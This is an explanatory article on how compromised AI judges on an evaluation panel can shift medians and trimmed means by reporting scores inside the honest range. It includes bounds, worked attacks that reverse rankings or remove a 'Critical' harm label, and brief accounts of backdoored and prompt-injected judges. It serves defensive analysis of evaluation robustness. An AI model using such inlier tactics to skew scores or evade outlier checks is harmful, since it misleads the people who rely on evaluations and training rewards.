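# Inlier attacks on medians and trimmed means of AI judge scores

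## How a panel of AI judges turns many scores into one

An AI judge is a language model, or another learned model, that scores another model's output. A panel is several AI judges scoring the same output, and an aggregation rule is the formula that combines their scores into one number. Developers who worry about a faulty or hijacked judge often choose a median or a trimmed mean, because a single extreme score cannot move either one far. An inlier attack is an attempt to shift the combined score using scores that look ordinary.

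### What the judges do, and why they sit in panels

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field's security problems, defines a judge as a function of the outputs under evaluation and a context that holds instructions, criteria and sometimes worked examples. The judge returns a score for one output, a preference between two, or a ranking of more. The judge model writes its score as text, and a small program called the parser extracts the number. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026), a paper on making panels robust, counts the parser as part of the judge because the parser typically falls back to a fixed value, such as zero, when the text is malformed or the model refuses to answer.

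Developers use judge scores to evaluate models, for instance by ranking them on a benchmark, and to train them. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce outputs like those that earned a high reward. In the older method, people compared pairs of outputs and labelled which was better, and these preference labels supplied the reward. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) summarises reinforcement learning from AI feedback as replacing those labels with model-generated preferences. Some newer methods, including *Rubric-Grounded RL* itself, use the judge's score directly instead of a comparison. In that method, the judge awards partial credit on each criterion in a rubric, a written list of what a good answer should contain.

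The same scoring set-up can be used both to evaluate models and to train them. *Rubricon* (2026) describes a way to generate rubrics for evaluating models, then uses those rubrics as the reward for training Qwen3.5-9B on 1,204 health prompts. A distorted score can therefore misplace a model on a leaderboard or reinforce the wrong behavior during training.

Until 2024 most evaluations relied on one large judge, usually GPT-4. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) argued that a single large judge is expensive and favours outputs from its own model family, and proposed a "Panel of LLM evaluators" instead. In the paper's chatbot ranking, the GPT-4 judge ranked another version of GPT-4 second, while human voters ranked it fourth. The panel had three smaller judges from different companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. On one set of factual questions,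 the panel's agreement with human graders was 0.763, compared with 0.627 for GPT-4, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On another set, Haiku alone did slightly better than the panel. The panel cost seven to eight times less to run than GPT-4.

Verga and colleagues used a vote for right-or-wrong verdicts. For scores from 1 to 5 they used the average, because three judges often produce no clear majority. They noted that other formulas might also work but did not pursue them. Averaging was later used in training too. In *Improving Large Vision and Language Models by Learning from a Panel* (2025), each model on the panel rates an answer from 1 to 5 on five qualities. Each judge's score is its total divided by 25, and the reward is the mean of these scores across the panel.

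More recent papers report smaller benefits from using a panel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine leading models from seven families gave about as much information as two independent voters, because they made the same mistakes on the same items. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, got about two effective votes from 32 judges when they counted only right and wrong answers, and 2.3 to 3.75 when they compared the panel's spread of answers with that of human annotators. In training, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, report that a plain average of judges did not beat the best single judge. Their panel did better only once they gave confident judges more weight and dropped the outputs on which the judges disagreed most.

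All of these results concern accuracy. A ninth judge that adds almost no information is still one more model for an attacker to take over, so a large panel could be worth having for protection against attacks even where the extra judges improve accuracy too little to justify the money.

### Mean, median, trimmed mean, geometric median

The mean of n judges' scores is their sum divided by n. The other rules for single scores start by sorting the scores from lowest to highest. The score at a given place in the sorted list is an order statistic, and the median is the middle one. The trimmed mean is the average of the n − 2k scores left after removing the k lowest and the k highest. With an odd number of judges, trimming until one score is left gives the median.

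If five judges score an answer 6, 6.5, 7, 7.5 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, the mean, median and trimmed mean are all 7. If the judge that gave 7.5 then fails, its parser might default to 0 or pick up a number from the text that was never a score, such as −1000.

| Rule | All five judges work | One returns 0 | One returns −1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.0 | 5.5 | −194.5 |
| Median | 7.0 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
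| Trimmed mean, k = 1 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

The mean keeps shifting as the bad score gets more extreme, but the median and the trimmed mean fall half a point below 7 and stay there.

With three judges and k = 1, the trimmed mean is the median, because only the middle score is left. With an even number of judges there is no single middle score, and the usual convention is to average the two middle ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that a four-judge panel split evenly on between 7.4% and 22.9% of cases, depending on the dataset, and so gives results for both the lower and the upper middle score. The name "trimmed mean" also covers more than one formula. Acharya and colleagues drop the scores farthest from the mean, on either side. For the panel with the 0, dropping one score this way gives 6.875, while trimming both ends gives 6.5. From here on, "trimmed mean"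 refers to the version that trims k scores from each end.

The geometric median combines scores from judges that each give several at once, such as for helpfulness, correctness and clarity. Each judge's scores form a point in space, and the geometric median is the point with the smallest total straight-line distance to all of them. It has no closed formula, so Acharya and colleagues start from the mean and repeatedly take a weighted average, giving less weight to judges far from the current estimate. When each judge gives only one score, the geometric median is the ordinary median.

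### The breakdown point

Statisticians compare rules for combining scores by their breakdown point, the smallest share of corrupted scores that can move the result without limit. Because panels are small, the number of corrupted scores is more informative than the percentage.

| Rule | Breakdown point | Corrupted judges it withstands, of three | Of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1/n | 0 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean, k = 1 | 2/n | 1 | 1 |
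| Median | half, rounded up to a whole judge | 1 | 2 |
| Geometric median | half, rounded up to a whole judge | 1 | 2 |

In general, the trimmed mean withstands k corrupted scores and fails at k + 1. No sensible rule withstands more corrupted scores than the median, because once corrupted judges form a majority, it is impossible to tell from the scores alone which side is honest. Acharya and colleagues point out that this limit is coarse in a three-judge panel, where a breakdown point of two thirds means that the panel withstands one corrupted judge and fails with two.

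Acharya and colleagues prove that the mean's error has no upper bound if any judge may be corrupt, but their proof relies on the corrupted score being able to be arbitrarily far away. If the parser rejects everything outside 0 to 10, one judge in a panel of five can move the mean by at most 2 points, which is a lot on that scale but not unbounded. For the median, breakdown on a bounded scale means that the corrupted judges can put the result anywhere on the scale. Below the breakdown point, they can still move the result, and the maximum bias measures how far.

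### Where these rules are in use

*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests language models as lawyers who must interview a simulated client and write a legal memo. It scores the results with GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and takes the median, so that if one judge is unusually strict or lenient, the other two outweigh it. When two judges give 1 and the third gives 0, the median is 1, while the mean is 0.67, a score no judge gave. The paper compares the median with the mean across 168,383 three-judge scores. On the two measures that call for the most legal judgment, using the mean would have changed more than half the scores by over 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

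The panel excludes a judge when the model under test comes from that judge's company, and takes the mean of the two remaining scores. This removes one known bias, but it also removes the protection that the median gave, because a single corrupted judge can distort a mean of two. The top five models on the leaderboard all come from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, so their scores are all two-judge means.

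Off-the-shelf tools offer the same choices. The *LLM Jury* documentation page for TruLens, an open-source evaluation library, lists the mean (the default), median, trimmed mean, majority vote and weighted mean. It describes the median as "robust to outlier judges" and recommends starting with three judges from different model families and either the median or the trimmed mean. Its trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest scores, so with three judges it equals the median.

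*LLM-FACETS* (Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser-based tool for people, such as compliance officers, who must audit AI systems without writing code. Its jury module combines scores by mean, median or trimmed mean. It displays the standard deviation of the judges' scores as a measure of disagreement and runs statistical outlier detection "to identify rogue judges".

### The attacker

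Suppose an attacker controls m of the n judges on a panel, leaving h = n − m honest judges. The compromised share is ε = m/n. The attacker decides what the compromised judges return, either on every output or only on chosen ones. The honest spread, σ, is the standard deviation of the honest judges' scores on a single output. In the five-judge example above, σ is about 0.7.

Attackers can compromise a judge in several ways. *BadJudge* (2025) describes backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a judge through its training data. Poisoning 1% of that data tripled the score the judge gave to the attacker's model, and an attacker who controlled the judge's weights raised it from 1.5 to 4.9 out of 5. Attackers can also hide instructions in the output being judged, which may fool some judges and not others. Al Masoud and colleagues describe an experiment by Maloyan and Namiot in which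 such attacks succeeded up to 73.8% of the time against a single model, but only 10% to 19% of the time against committees of seven different models.

Medians and trimmed means are a defence when most judges are still sound, but some attacks could affect the whole panel. The survey also covers work by Ding and colleagues, who changed a judge's preferences through subtle edits to the rubric alone. Judges on a panel usually share a rubric, so such an edit could affect all of them at once, and no aggregation rule helps when there are no honest scores left.

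The attacker wants certain outputs to score higher or lower than they deserve, and knows roughly how the honest judges will score. This knowledge is easy to get, because anyone can download an open-weight judge, or pay for access to a commercial one, and run it on the output. Zhang and colleagues print their judge prompts in full, and Acharya and colleagues have released about 28,000 sets of scores from 13 judges. The attacker also wants to go unnoticed, since an operator who spots a compromised judge will replace it.

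How well such an attacker can hide depends on whether its score falls inside the honest range, the interval between the lowest and highest honest scores for that output. A score inside this range is an inlier score. If the honest judges give 6, 6.5, 7 and 8 out of 10, a 6.2 is an inlier score, while a 0 is inside the scale but far outside the honest range.

Acharya and colleagues give an example that shows the difference. The right scores on two qualities are both 2.5 out of 5, and a corrupted judge returns 0 and 5. They call each of these scores plausible on its own, which is true in the sense that the scale allows it. But the honest judges in the example cluster around 2.5, so on each quality the corrupted score is about as extreme as it could be. A test with scores like these shows how a rule handles values at the ends of the scale, not how it handles inlier scores.

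The tools described above are designed for bad judges whose scores look extreme. TruLens recommends the median as a protection against outlier judges, and Lucas and colleagues look for rogue judges among the statistical outliers. However, Acharya and colleagues prove a bound on the geometric median's error that holds whatever the corrupted scores look like, as long as they are a minority, although the failures that motivate their work all produce scores far from the truth. Expecting extreme scores is reasonable when failures are accidental. In Acharya and colleagues' data, parser failures that produced a score of zero affected 0.6% of cases on one benchmark and 3.4% on another, and reached 33% for the smallest judge on the second. But an attacker with a fair idea of the honest scores can choose a score that lies among them.

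## Why a score inside the honest range can move the result as far as an extreme one

Medians and trimmed means depend on how many scores lie on each side of the middle of the sorted list, but not on how extreme the scores at the ends are. A compromised judge that reports a very high score adds one to the upper side, which moves the middle higher among the honest scores, and a moderately high score can move it just as far.

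Suppose seven judges score an answer from 0 to 10. Five are honest and give 5.0, 5.6, 6.0, 6.4 and 7.0, so their median is 6.0. An attacker controls the other two and wants the answer to score higher. If both report 10, three points above the highest honest score, the median of all seven scores is 6.4. The median is also 6.4 if both report 6.4, which is within the honest range.

### How far the median can move

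There are exact limits on this shift for any panel with an odd number of judges, as long as the attacker controls fewer than half of them. Let x(1) be the lowest honest score, x(2) the next lowest, and so on up to x(h), the highest. Let p = (n + 1)/2, which is the median's place in the full list. Then:

x(p − m) ≤ median ≤ x(p)

The median is the p-th score from the bottom of the full list and also the p-th from the top. The p honest scores x(1) to x(p) are all at or below x(p), so the median's upper limit is x(p), whatever the compromised judges report. The p honest scores x(p − m) to x(h) are all at or above x(p − m), so its lower limit is x(p − m). *Phocas* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018) uses the same kind of counting to prove limits for every place in the list that a trimmed mean keeps. The paper is about training a model across many machines, some of which may send false values.

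The attacker reaches the upper limit once all the compromised scores are at x(p) or above, and higher scores don't move the median any further. In the example, p is 4, so the median must lie between x(2) = 5.6 and x(4) = 6.4. Any pair of reports between 6.4 and 7.0 gives the full shift without leaving the honest range. The attacker usually has to estimate the honest scores, but a slight underestimate reduces the shift only slightly, since two reports of 6.3 still give a median of 6.3.

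The limits on the median widen as the attacker compromises more judges. With one compromised judge in a panel of seven, the median stays between the third and fourth of the six honest scores. With three, it can be anywhere from the lowest to the highest of the four honest scores. *Byzantine Agreement with Median Validity* (Stolz and Wattenhofer, 2016) applies the same trade-off to computers that must agree on a number when some of them are faulty. The agreed number must be close to the honest median, but the allowed distance grows with the number of faults the system must tolerate. At the maximum number of faults, the agreed number only has to lie within the honest range.

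*DORA* (2023) describes a protocol for agreeing on outside data, such as prices, for use on a blockchain, and gives a case where the result moves across the whole honest range. In the protocol's smallest version, one of four computers is faulty, and the protocol takes the median of only three reports. Two honest computers report a low value and the third reports a high one, so the honest median is the low value. If the protocol uses one low report, the high report and a faulty report that is higher still, the median is the high value. A faulty report equal to the high value, and so inside the honest range, would have the same effect. A panel of four AI judges would have the same weakness if its operator took the first three scores to arrive and an honest judge was slow.

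Three-judge panels are common, and a single compromised judge on one can set the median anywhere between the two honest scores, but not outside them. If the honest judges give 0.4 and 0.8 and the compromised judge reports 0.7, the panel's score is 0.7. The compromised judge can influence the result unless the two honest scores are equal. Zhang and colleagues' reasoning for their three-judge median covers only a judge who is stricter or more lenient than both of the others. Their judges make many small decisions about each legal memo or interview, and each score is a rate over those decisions, so two honest judges can agree on most of them and still give different scores.

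### How far the trimmed mean can move

When k is at least m, the same counting argument applies to every score the trimmed mean keeps (places k + 1 to n − k), so the score at place j cannot be above x(j). The highest possible trimmed mean is therefore the average of x(k + 1) to x(n − k). The attacker reaches it by having every compromised judge report x(n − k) or more. The lowest possible trimmed mean is the average of x(k + 1 − m) to x(n − k − m).

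With k = 2, the example's upper limit is the average of 6.0, 6.4 and 7.0, which is 6.47. Two reports of 7.0 reach it, as do two reports of 10. Because k equals m here, the attacker must at least match the highest honest score to get the full shift, although two reports of 6.9 come close, at 6.43. When k is larger than m, a score below the highest honest score is enough. These limits also apply to panels with an even number of judges, where the usual median is a trimmed mean that keeps the two middle scores.

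*Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026), a statistics paper on combining estimates from many machines, uses a related fact. A false value above every honest value is among the m highest, so trimming the k highest removes it. Any false value that survives lies within the honest range, so the paper can limit the error without assuming any limit on the size of the false values. The proof also allows for up to 2k honest values that trimming removes and up to k false values that survive.

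Compromised judges can shift a trimmed mean even when trimming removes all their scores, because it also removes honest scores from the other end. If the compromised judges in the example both report 10, the trimmed mean drops both 10s and the two lowest scores, the honest 5.0 and 5.6. The remaining scores are all honest, but their average is still 6.47.

The same problem arose with Libor, a benchmark interest rate calculated as a trimmed mean of rates that a panel of banks submitted each day. *Are Interest Rate Fixings Fixed?* (Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam, 2012) describes a "rather common misconception" that one bank cannot manipulate the rate with a high or low submission, because the trimming will discard it. Its example is the three-month Australian dollar rate for 29 June 2012, when seven banks submitted rates and the calculation dropped the highest and the lowest. If the bank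 with the lowest rate had instead matched the highest, 4.03%, the calculation would have dropped the second-lowest rate, 3.99%, and included one of the two 4.03% rates. The average of the five remaining rates would have risen by 0.008 percentage points.

That is a tiny change, but Deutsche Bank had calculated in 2008 that a move of 0.01 percentage points in Libor or its euro counterpart, Euribor, could make or lose it 68 million euros. Using submissions from 2005 to 2012, Eisl and colleagues estimated how far banks could have moved each rate on average:

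| Rate | Banks on the panel | Shift by one bank (percentage points) | Shift by three banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian dollar Libor | 7 | 0.0113 | 0.0347 |
| US dollar Libor | 18 | 0.0045 | 0.0150 |
| Euribor | 43 | 0.0017 | 0.0054 |

They also found that switching to the median would have reduced the effect by about a third. The larger panels were harder to move, but comparing these rates can't show how much of that was due to panel size, because Euribor also trimmed a smaller share of the submissions and its banks answered a different question.

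A limited shift can still do serious damage. In one of Xie and colleagues' experiments, 6 of 20 machines sent the sum of all the honest values multiplied by -10^20, and training with the trimmed mean converged to a bad solution. If the rule trims at least six values from each end, the multiplier makes no difference, because values at the edge of the honest range would have given the same average.

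When k is smaller than m, the trimmed mean has reached its breakdown point. Up to m − k compromised scores survive trimming at one end, so their size affects the average again. With k = 1 in the example, two reports of 10 leave one 10 in the average, which rises to 7.0. A panel of seven using the trimmed mean in TruLens would have this problem once an attacker controlled two judges.

### When the mean moves less than the median

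The usual ranking of the rules reverses when the attacker stays close to the honest scores. For the seven-judge panel, where each rule gives 6.0 on the honest scores alone, the results are:

| Rule | Both report 6.4 | Both report 7.0 | Both report 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.11 | 6.29 | 7.14 |
| Trimmed mean, k = 1 | 6.16 | 6.40 | 7.00 |
| Trimmed mean, k = 2 | 6.27 | 6.47 | 6.47 |
| Median | 6.40 | 6.40 | 6.40 |

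More trimming gives more protection when the two compromised judges both report 10 but less when they both report 6.4, so the median, which trims the most, does best in the first case and worst in the second. The mean gives every score a weight of one seventh, so raising both compromised scores by 0.1 raises the mean by about 0.03. The median equals the compromised scores as long as they match and lie between 6.0 and 6.4, so within that range it rises by the full 0.1. In this example, the mean moves further than the median only when the compromised judges report more than 7.4, which is outside the honest range.

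This does not make the mean safer in general. An attacker facing a mean would report 10 unless the operator could reject outliers. Even an attacker who stays inside the honest range can sometimes move the mean further than the median. If the honest scores are 5.9, 6.0, 6.0, 6.1 and 9.0, two reports of 9.0 move the mean from 6.6 to 7.29 but the median only from 6.0 to 6.1. The median is hard to move when the honest scores near the middle are close together, and how close they typically are depends on the honest spread, σ.

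The median's resistance to exaggerated grades is usually considered a strength. Balinski and Laraki (2007), in *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking*, studied juries that grade competitors, as in figure skating and wine tasting. They note that competitions often drop the one or two highest and lowest grades because a judge may try to manipulate the outcome, as one did at the 2002 Winter Olympics. The median is what they call "strategy-proof-in-grading", meaning that a judge whose grade is above the final grade cannot raise the final grade further, and a judge whose grade is below it cannot lower it.

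With a trimmed mean, a judge whose score is already above the result can sometimes still raise the result by reporting a higher score. If one compromised judge in the example reports 7.0 and the other reports 6.4, the trimmed mean with k = 2 is 6.27. The second judge can raise it to 6.47 by reporting 7.0 as well.

Moving a score further from the median without crossing it leaves the median unchanged. This helps against a judge who exaggerates a sincere opinion, but does little against an attacker who moves a judge's score from one side of the median to the other. It also lets the attacker choose a moderate score without losing any influence. The attacker's gain depends on what the compromised judges would have reported otherwise. If they would have given 6.5 and 6.8, the median would have been 6.4 anyway and the attack achieves nothing. If they would have given 5.2 and 5.4, the median would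 have been 5.6, so the same attack raises it by 0.8. An attacker who wants a higher score therefore does best to take over judges that tend to score low.

### Reversing a ranking

People often use judge scores to decide which of two outputs is better, and an attacker can then lower one output's score while raising the other's. Suppose the same five honest judges give a second answer 4.6, 5.2, 5.6, 6.0 and 6.6, each 0.4 below that judge's score for the first answer. The compromised judges report 5.6 for the first answer and 6.0 for the second. The medians are then 5.6 and 6.0, so the second answer wins, although all five honest judges preferred the first and all the compromised scores were within the honest range.

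With the same reports, the mean would have kept the first answer ahead, 5.89 to 5.71. A vote in which each judge named the better answer would also have kept it ahead, because the attacker has only two of the seven votes.

*SoK* (Li and Pournaras, 2024), a survey of ways to order blockchain transactions, describes the same weakness. Going first can be profitable, so some systems ask several computers when they received each transaction and order transactions by the median time. In the survey's example, three computers report receiving one message at 3:00, 3:02 and 3:04, and another at 3:01, 3:03 and 3:05. The computer with the middle times can reverse the order by swapping its two reports, which changes the medians to 3:03 for the first message and 3:02 for the second.

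Li and Pournaras report a belief that this is hard in practice because the attacker must hold the median position. Their example shows that the attacker doesn't need to hold it. The computer that received the first message at 3:00 could report 3:04, which would move the first message's median to 3:04 and put it after the second message. The computer with the latest times could also reverse the order by reporting 3:01 for the second message.

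Li and Pournaras's condition for a safe ordering follows from the limits on the median. For judge scores, answer A is certain to stay ahead of answer B if x(p − m) for A is higher than x(p) for B. In the example, the first answer's median could fall to 5.6 and the second's could rise to 6.0, so the condition fails. An operator cannot check the condition directly while the panel is running, because that would require knowing which scores are honest. Li and Pournaras say the same of their version and use it only for analysis.

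### A robustness claim that does not hold

*No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) describes a system that uses medians to evaluate medical answers for harm. Five language models each give an answer a score from 0 to 1 for each of seven kinds of harm, such as false information or loss of privacy. The system takes the median score for each kind and labels the answer "Critical" if any of the seven medians is 0.4 or higher.

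According to a proposition in the paper's appendix, if two of the five judges are adversarial or unreliable, the combined score equals the median of the other three, so two such judges "cannot corrupt the verdict".

Suppose the three honest scores are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5. Their median is 0.5, so the system should label the answer Critical. If the two compromised judges both report 0.2, the median of all five scores (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5) is 0.2, and the system does not flag the answer.

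Changing the lowest and highest scores does not change the median if the three middle scores stay fixed, but the proposition wrongly assumes that two bad judges will supply those two scores. The proposition still holds if one bad judge reports at or below the honest median and the other at or above it. It also holds if the honest median equals the next honest score in the direction of the attack. For instance, two low reports cannot move the median of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5. Two judges that fail independently may well report on opposite sides of the honest median, but an attacker who controls both will put them on the same side.

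Comparing the median of five judges' scores with a threshold amounts to a majority vote. The median is 0.4 or higher exactly when at least three judges give 0.4 or higher. Two compromised judges therefore need one honest judge on their side of the threshold. They can overturn the honest judges' verdict if it was split two to one, but not if it was unanimous.

One of the paper's worked examples shows how little it can take to move the result. The model is asked about a girl with fever and a rash after a trip to Indonesia, and it answers that the most likely cause is the bacterium that causes typhoid fever. The published scores for false or incomplete information appear below, next to a version in which an attacker controls Gemma and Nemotron.

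| Judge | Published score | With two compromised judges |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-14B | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.60 | 0.30 (compromised) |
| Nemotron-30B | 0.60 | 0.30 (compromised) |
| OLMo-32B | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Median | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The three honest scores have a median of 0.50, so if the paper's claim held, the answer would be labeled Critical. The actual median is 0.30, and no other kind of harm in this example has a median above 0.20, so the answer loses its Critical label. The weighted total reported alongside the label falls from 0.24 to 0.165, which puts the answer in the paper's low-harm comparison group.

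The attacker could use any two of the four judges other than Ministral, which is six of the ten possible pairs. A pair that includes Ministral would fail, because the remaining judges all gave 0.50 or more. Two compromised judges need a third vote, and a judge that is lenient but not compromised can provide it. Ministral wrote the answer, and Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa suspect that it may be lenient towards its own work.

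In this case the attack might have produced the better label. According to the paper, the symptoms are a textbook presentation of typhoid fever, so the original Critical verdict may have been a false alarm. But the arithmetic would be the same for a dangerous answer that received the same scores.

An attacker can also create false alarms, which the system's design makes easier than hiding harm. The compromised judges can falsely flag an answer by raising just one of the seven medians to 0.4, whereas to hide a harmful answer they have to bring every median that is at or above 0.4 below that threshold. In the same example, the scores for damage to people's trust in medical knowledge were 0.00, 0.50, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30. The authors present this as a success for the median, since Gemma's lone 0.50 left the result at 0.20. If any two of the other four judges had also reported 0.50, the median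 would have been 0.50 and the answer would have been Critical on this count too.

The paper's other worked example would have withstood such an attack. No judge gave its answer, which was about eye charts, more than 0.30 for any kind of harm. An attacker who controlled any two of the five judges could not have raised the median score above 0.30.

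## How much bias a breakdown point still allows

In every example so far where compromised judges moved a median, they were a minority of the panel, which kept the attack below the median's breakdown point. Loh (2025), in *Short course on robust statistics*, calls the breakdown point a "very rough notion" and notes that it does not depend on the distribution of the data. The median therefore has the same breakdown point whether the honest judges agree to within a tenth of a point or are four points apart.

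In *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, Ke and Avella Medina (2026) study how many scores someone must change to move the result by a given finite amount, and how far someone can move it by changing m scores. The classical breakdown point measures how many scores someone must change to move the result infinitely far.

Suppose seven honest judges give 5.0, 5.4, 5.8, 6.0, 6.2, 6.6 and 7.0, so the median is 6.0. Changing one score can move the median by at most 0.2, changing two by at most 0.6, and changing three by at most 1.0. Changing four can move it without limit. An operator who cares about shifts of half a point should therefore worry about two compromised judges, even though the classical breakdown point is four in seven.

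On a scale from 1 to 10 no error is infinite, so someone has to decide what counts as failure. The same is true of correlations, which always lie between −1 and 1. *Fast robust correlation for high-dimensional data* (2017) defines their breakdown value as the smallest share of false data that makes two perfectly correlated quantities appear negatively correlated. A panel operator could similarly say that the panel fails when compromised judges bring the result below a pass mark of 5. If every honest judge gives an answer 8 and every compromised judge gives it 1, the mean falls below 5 once more than 43% of the panel is compromised, and the median does once more than half is. The classical breakdown points, one judge for the mean and half the panel for the median, suggest a much bigger difference.

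### Huber's contamination model

To say how far a minority can move the result, we need a model of where the scores come from. The usual one is the contamination model that the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964:

F = (1 − ε)F₀ + εH

Each score comes from the honest distribution F₀ with probability 1 − ε, and from any distribution H the attacker chooses with probability ε. F₀ is usually a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The maximum bias is the furthest that any H can move the combined score from the centre of F₀, in a panel so large that random variation is negligible.

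*When does the Tukey median work?* (2020) defines the breakdown point as the smallest ε at which the maximum bias becomes infinite. The breakdown point doesn't show how large the bias can get at smaller values of ε, which is what matters when an attacker controls only one or two judges.

### The median's maximum bias

Loh derives the median's maximum bias in one step. To push the median up as far as possible, the attacker puts every false score above it. Only honest scores then lie below the median, and they make up a share 1 − ε of all the scores. The median b, measured from the honest centre, is the point with half of all scores below it:

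(1 − ε) · Φ(b/σ) = 1/2

b = σ · Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε)))

Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point z standard deviations above its centre, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share back into a number of standard deviations. With ε = 20%, the fraction in the formula is 0.625, so the median moves to the score that 62.5% of honest scores fall below, which is 0.32σ above the centre.

| Compromised share ε | Median's maximum bias | Honest scores that lie farther from the centre than this |
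|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.14σ | 89% |
| 20% | 0.32σ | 75% |
| 30% | 0.57σ | 57% |
| 40% | 0.97σ | 33% |

The last column shows that an attacker can cause these shifts with scores that look ordinary. With ε = 20%, compromised judges get the full shift by reporting a score 0.32σ above the honest centre. Three quarters of the honest scores are farther from the centre than that, so any test that looks for scores far from the centre would flag honest judges before the compromised ones.

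The bias starts with the first compromised judge, grows steadily, and then climbs steeply as the compromised share nears 50%. At 49%, it is still only 2.1σ.

Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar (2001), in *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*, credit Huber with showing that, for every ε, the median has the smallest maximum bias of all translation-equivariant rules. The mean, the median and the trimmed mean are all translation-equivariant, meaning that adding the same amount to every score adds that amount to the result.

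Loh proves this with two patterns of scores. With ε = 20%, compromised judges can add scores on the upper side of the honest distribution until all the scores together are symmetric about a point 0.32σ above the honest centre. Adding scores on the lower side instead gives the same shape centred 0.32σ below. Any translation-equivariant rule gives results 0.64σ apart for these two patterns, but the correct result is the same for both, so the rule must be wrong by at least 0.32σ on one of them. The proof requires a symmetric honest distribution with a single peak, and it covers only rules that work from the scores for one output. An operator with other information, such as each judge's past record, might do better.

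The figures in the table assume that the compromised judges would otherwise have scored like the rest. *When does the Tukey median work?* also defines maximum bias for an attacker who can remove honest data as well as add false data. For the median and normal scores, the worst such attack takes over the judges who would have scored lowest, and the maximum bias becomes σ · Φ⁻¹(1/2 + ε), or 0.25σ at 10%, 0.52σ at 20%, 0.84σ at 30% and 1.28σ at 40%. An attacker will rarely know which judges would score lowest on each output, but some judges score lower than others on almost everything, so the bias an attacker can cause in practice probably lies between the two sets of figures.

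### The trimmed mean's maximum bias

Let t = k/n be the share of scores that a trimmed mean removes from each end. If t is at least ε, the bias is bounded, and the worst attack puts every false score above all the honest ones.

The scores that survive trimming are then all honest and run from a to b, in standard deviations from the centre:

a = Φ⁻¹(t/(1 − ε)) and b = Φ⁻¹((1 − t)/(1 − ε))

Their average is the maximum bias, where φ is the height of the normal curve:

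σ · (1 − ε)/(1 − 2t) · [φ(a) − φ(b)]

When t equals ε, b is infinite and φ(b) is zero. With ε = 20%, trimming 20% from each end gives a maximum bias of 0.42σ. Trimming 25% lowers it to 0.37σ, and trimming 30% lowers it to 0.35σ. As t approaches 50%, the maximum bias approaches the median's 0.32σ.

By this measure the median is always the better choice, but the ranking again reverses when the false scores stay close to the honest centre. If all the compromised judges report the same score and ε = 20%, the shifts are:

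| False scores above the honest centre by | Mean | Trimmed mean, t = 20% | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32σ | 0.06σ | 0.11σ | 0.32σ |
| 1σ | 0.20σ | 0.31σ | 0.32σ |
| 2σ | 0.40σ | 0.41σ | 0.32σ |
| Any amount | No limit | 0.42σ | 0.32σ |

The mean moves less than the median as long as the false scores stay within 1.6σ of the centre, where about 89% of honest scores also lie. An operator who could reliably reject everything beyond that distance would be better off with the mean, at least against this attack. That would be hard, because the operator would have to estimate the centre and σ from scores that include the attacker's.

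### Small panels

The formulas above describe very large panels, but most panels of AI judges have between three and nine members. On a panel of n judges, the exact upper limit on the median is x(p), the honest score in place p = (n + 1)/2 from the bottom. If the honest scores are independent and normal, x(p) has a known average value, called an expected normal order statistic. For example, if one of three judges is compromised, x(p) is the higher of the two honest scores, which is on average 0.56σ above the centre.

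| Compromised judges | Share ε | Median: average shift | Trimmed mean with k = m: average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 33% | 0.56σ | 0.56σ |
| 1 of 5 | 20% | 0.30σ | 0.34σ |
| 1 of 7 | 14% | 0.20σ | 0.25σ |
| 2 of 5 | 40% | 0.85σ | 0.85σ |
| 2 of 7 | 29% | 0.50σ | 0.55σ |
| 3 of 7 | 43% | 1.03σ | 1.03σ |

These shifts are averages over many outputs, for an attacker who always reports a high enough score. On a single output, the shift can be zero or much larger than the average.

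The shift can also be hard to see on a single output. The median score of five honest judges already varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.54σ, more than the 0.30σ that one compromised judge can add. But averaging over a thousand outputs, as a leaderboard does, cancels out the chance errors and leaves any shift that always goes the same way.

### More judges help only if they are honest

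Adding judges reduces the median's average shift if the number of compromised judges stays the same, but not if their share of the panel does. With one compromised judge, the shift falls from 0.56σ in a panel of three to 0.15σ in a panel of nine. With a fifth of the judges compromised, the shift is 0.30σ in a panel of five, 0.31σ in a panel of fifteen and just over 0.31σ in a panel of twenty-five, and it approaches 0.32σ in large panels.

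The attack determines whether the number or the share of compromised judges stays fixed as more judges are added. An attacker who has stolen access to one judge still controls only that one. If the attack is an instruction hidden in the output that fools about one model in five, new judges will fall for it at about the same rate, so the share stays fixed.

*Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) gives the general form of this result. For ε below one fifth, the median's squared error is at most a constant times σ²(1/n + ε²). The 1/n term comes from chance and shrinks as n grows, but the ε² term comes from the false scores and does not depend on n. At ε = 10%, the two terms are equal when n = 100.

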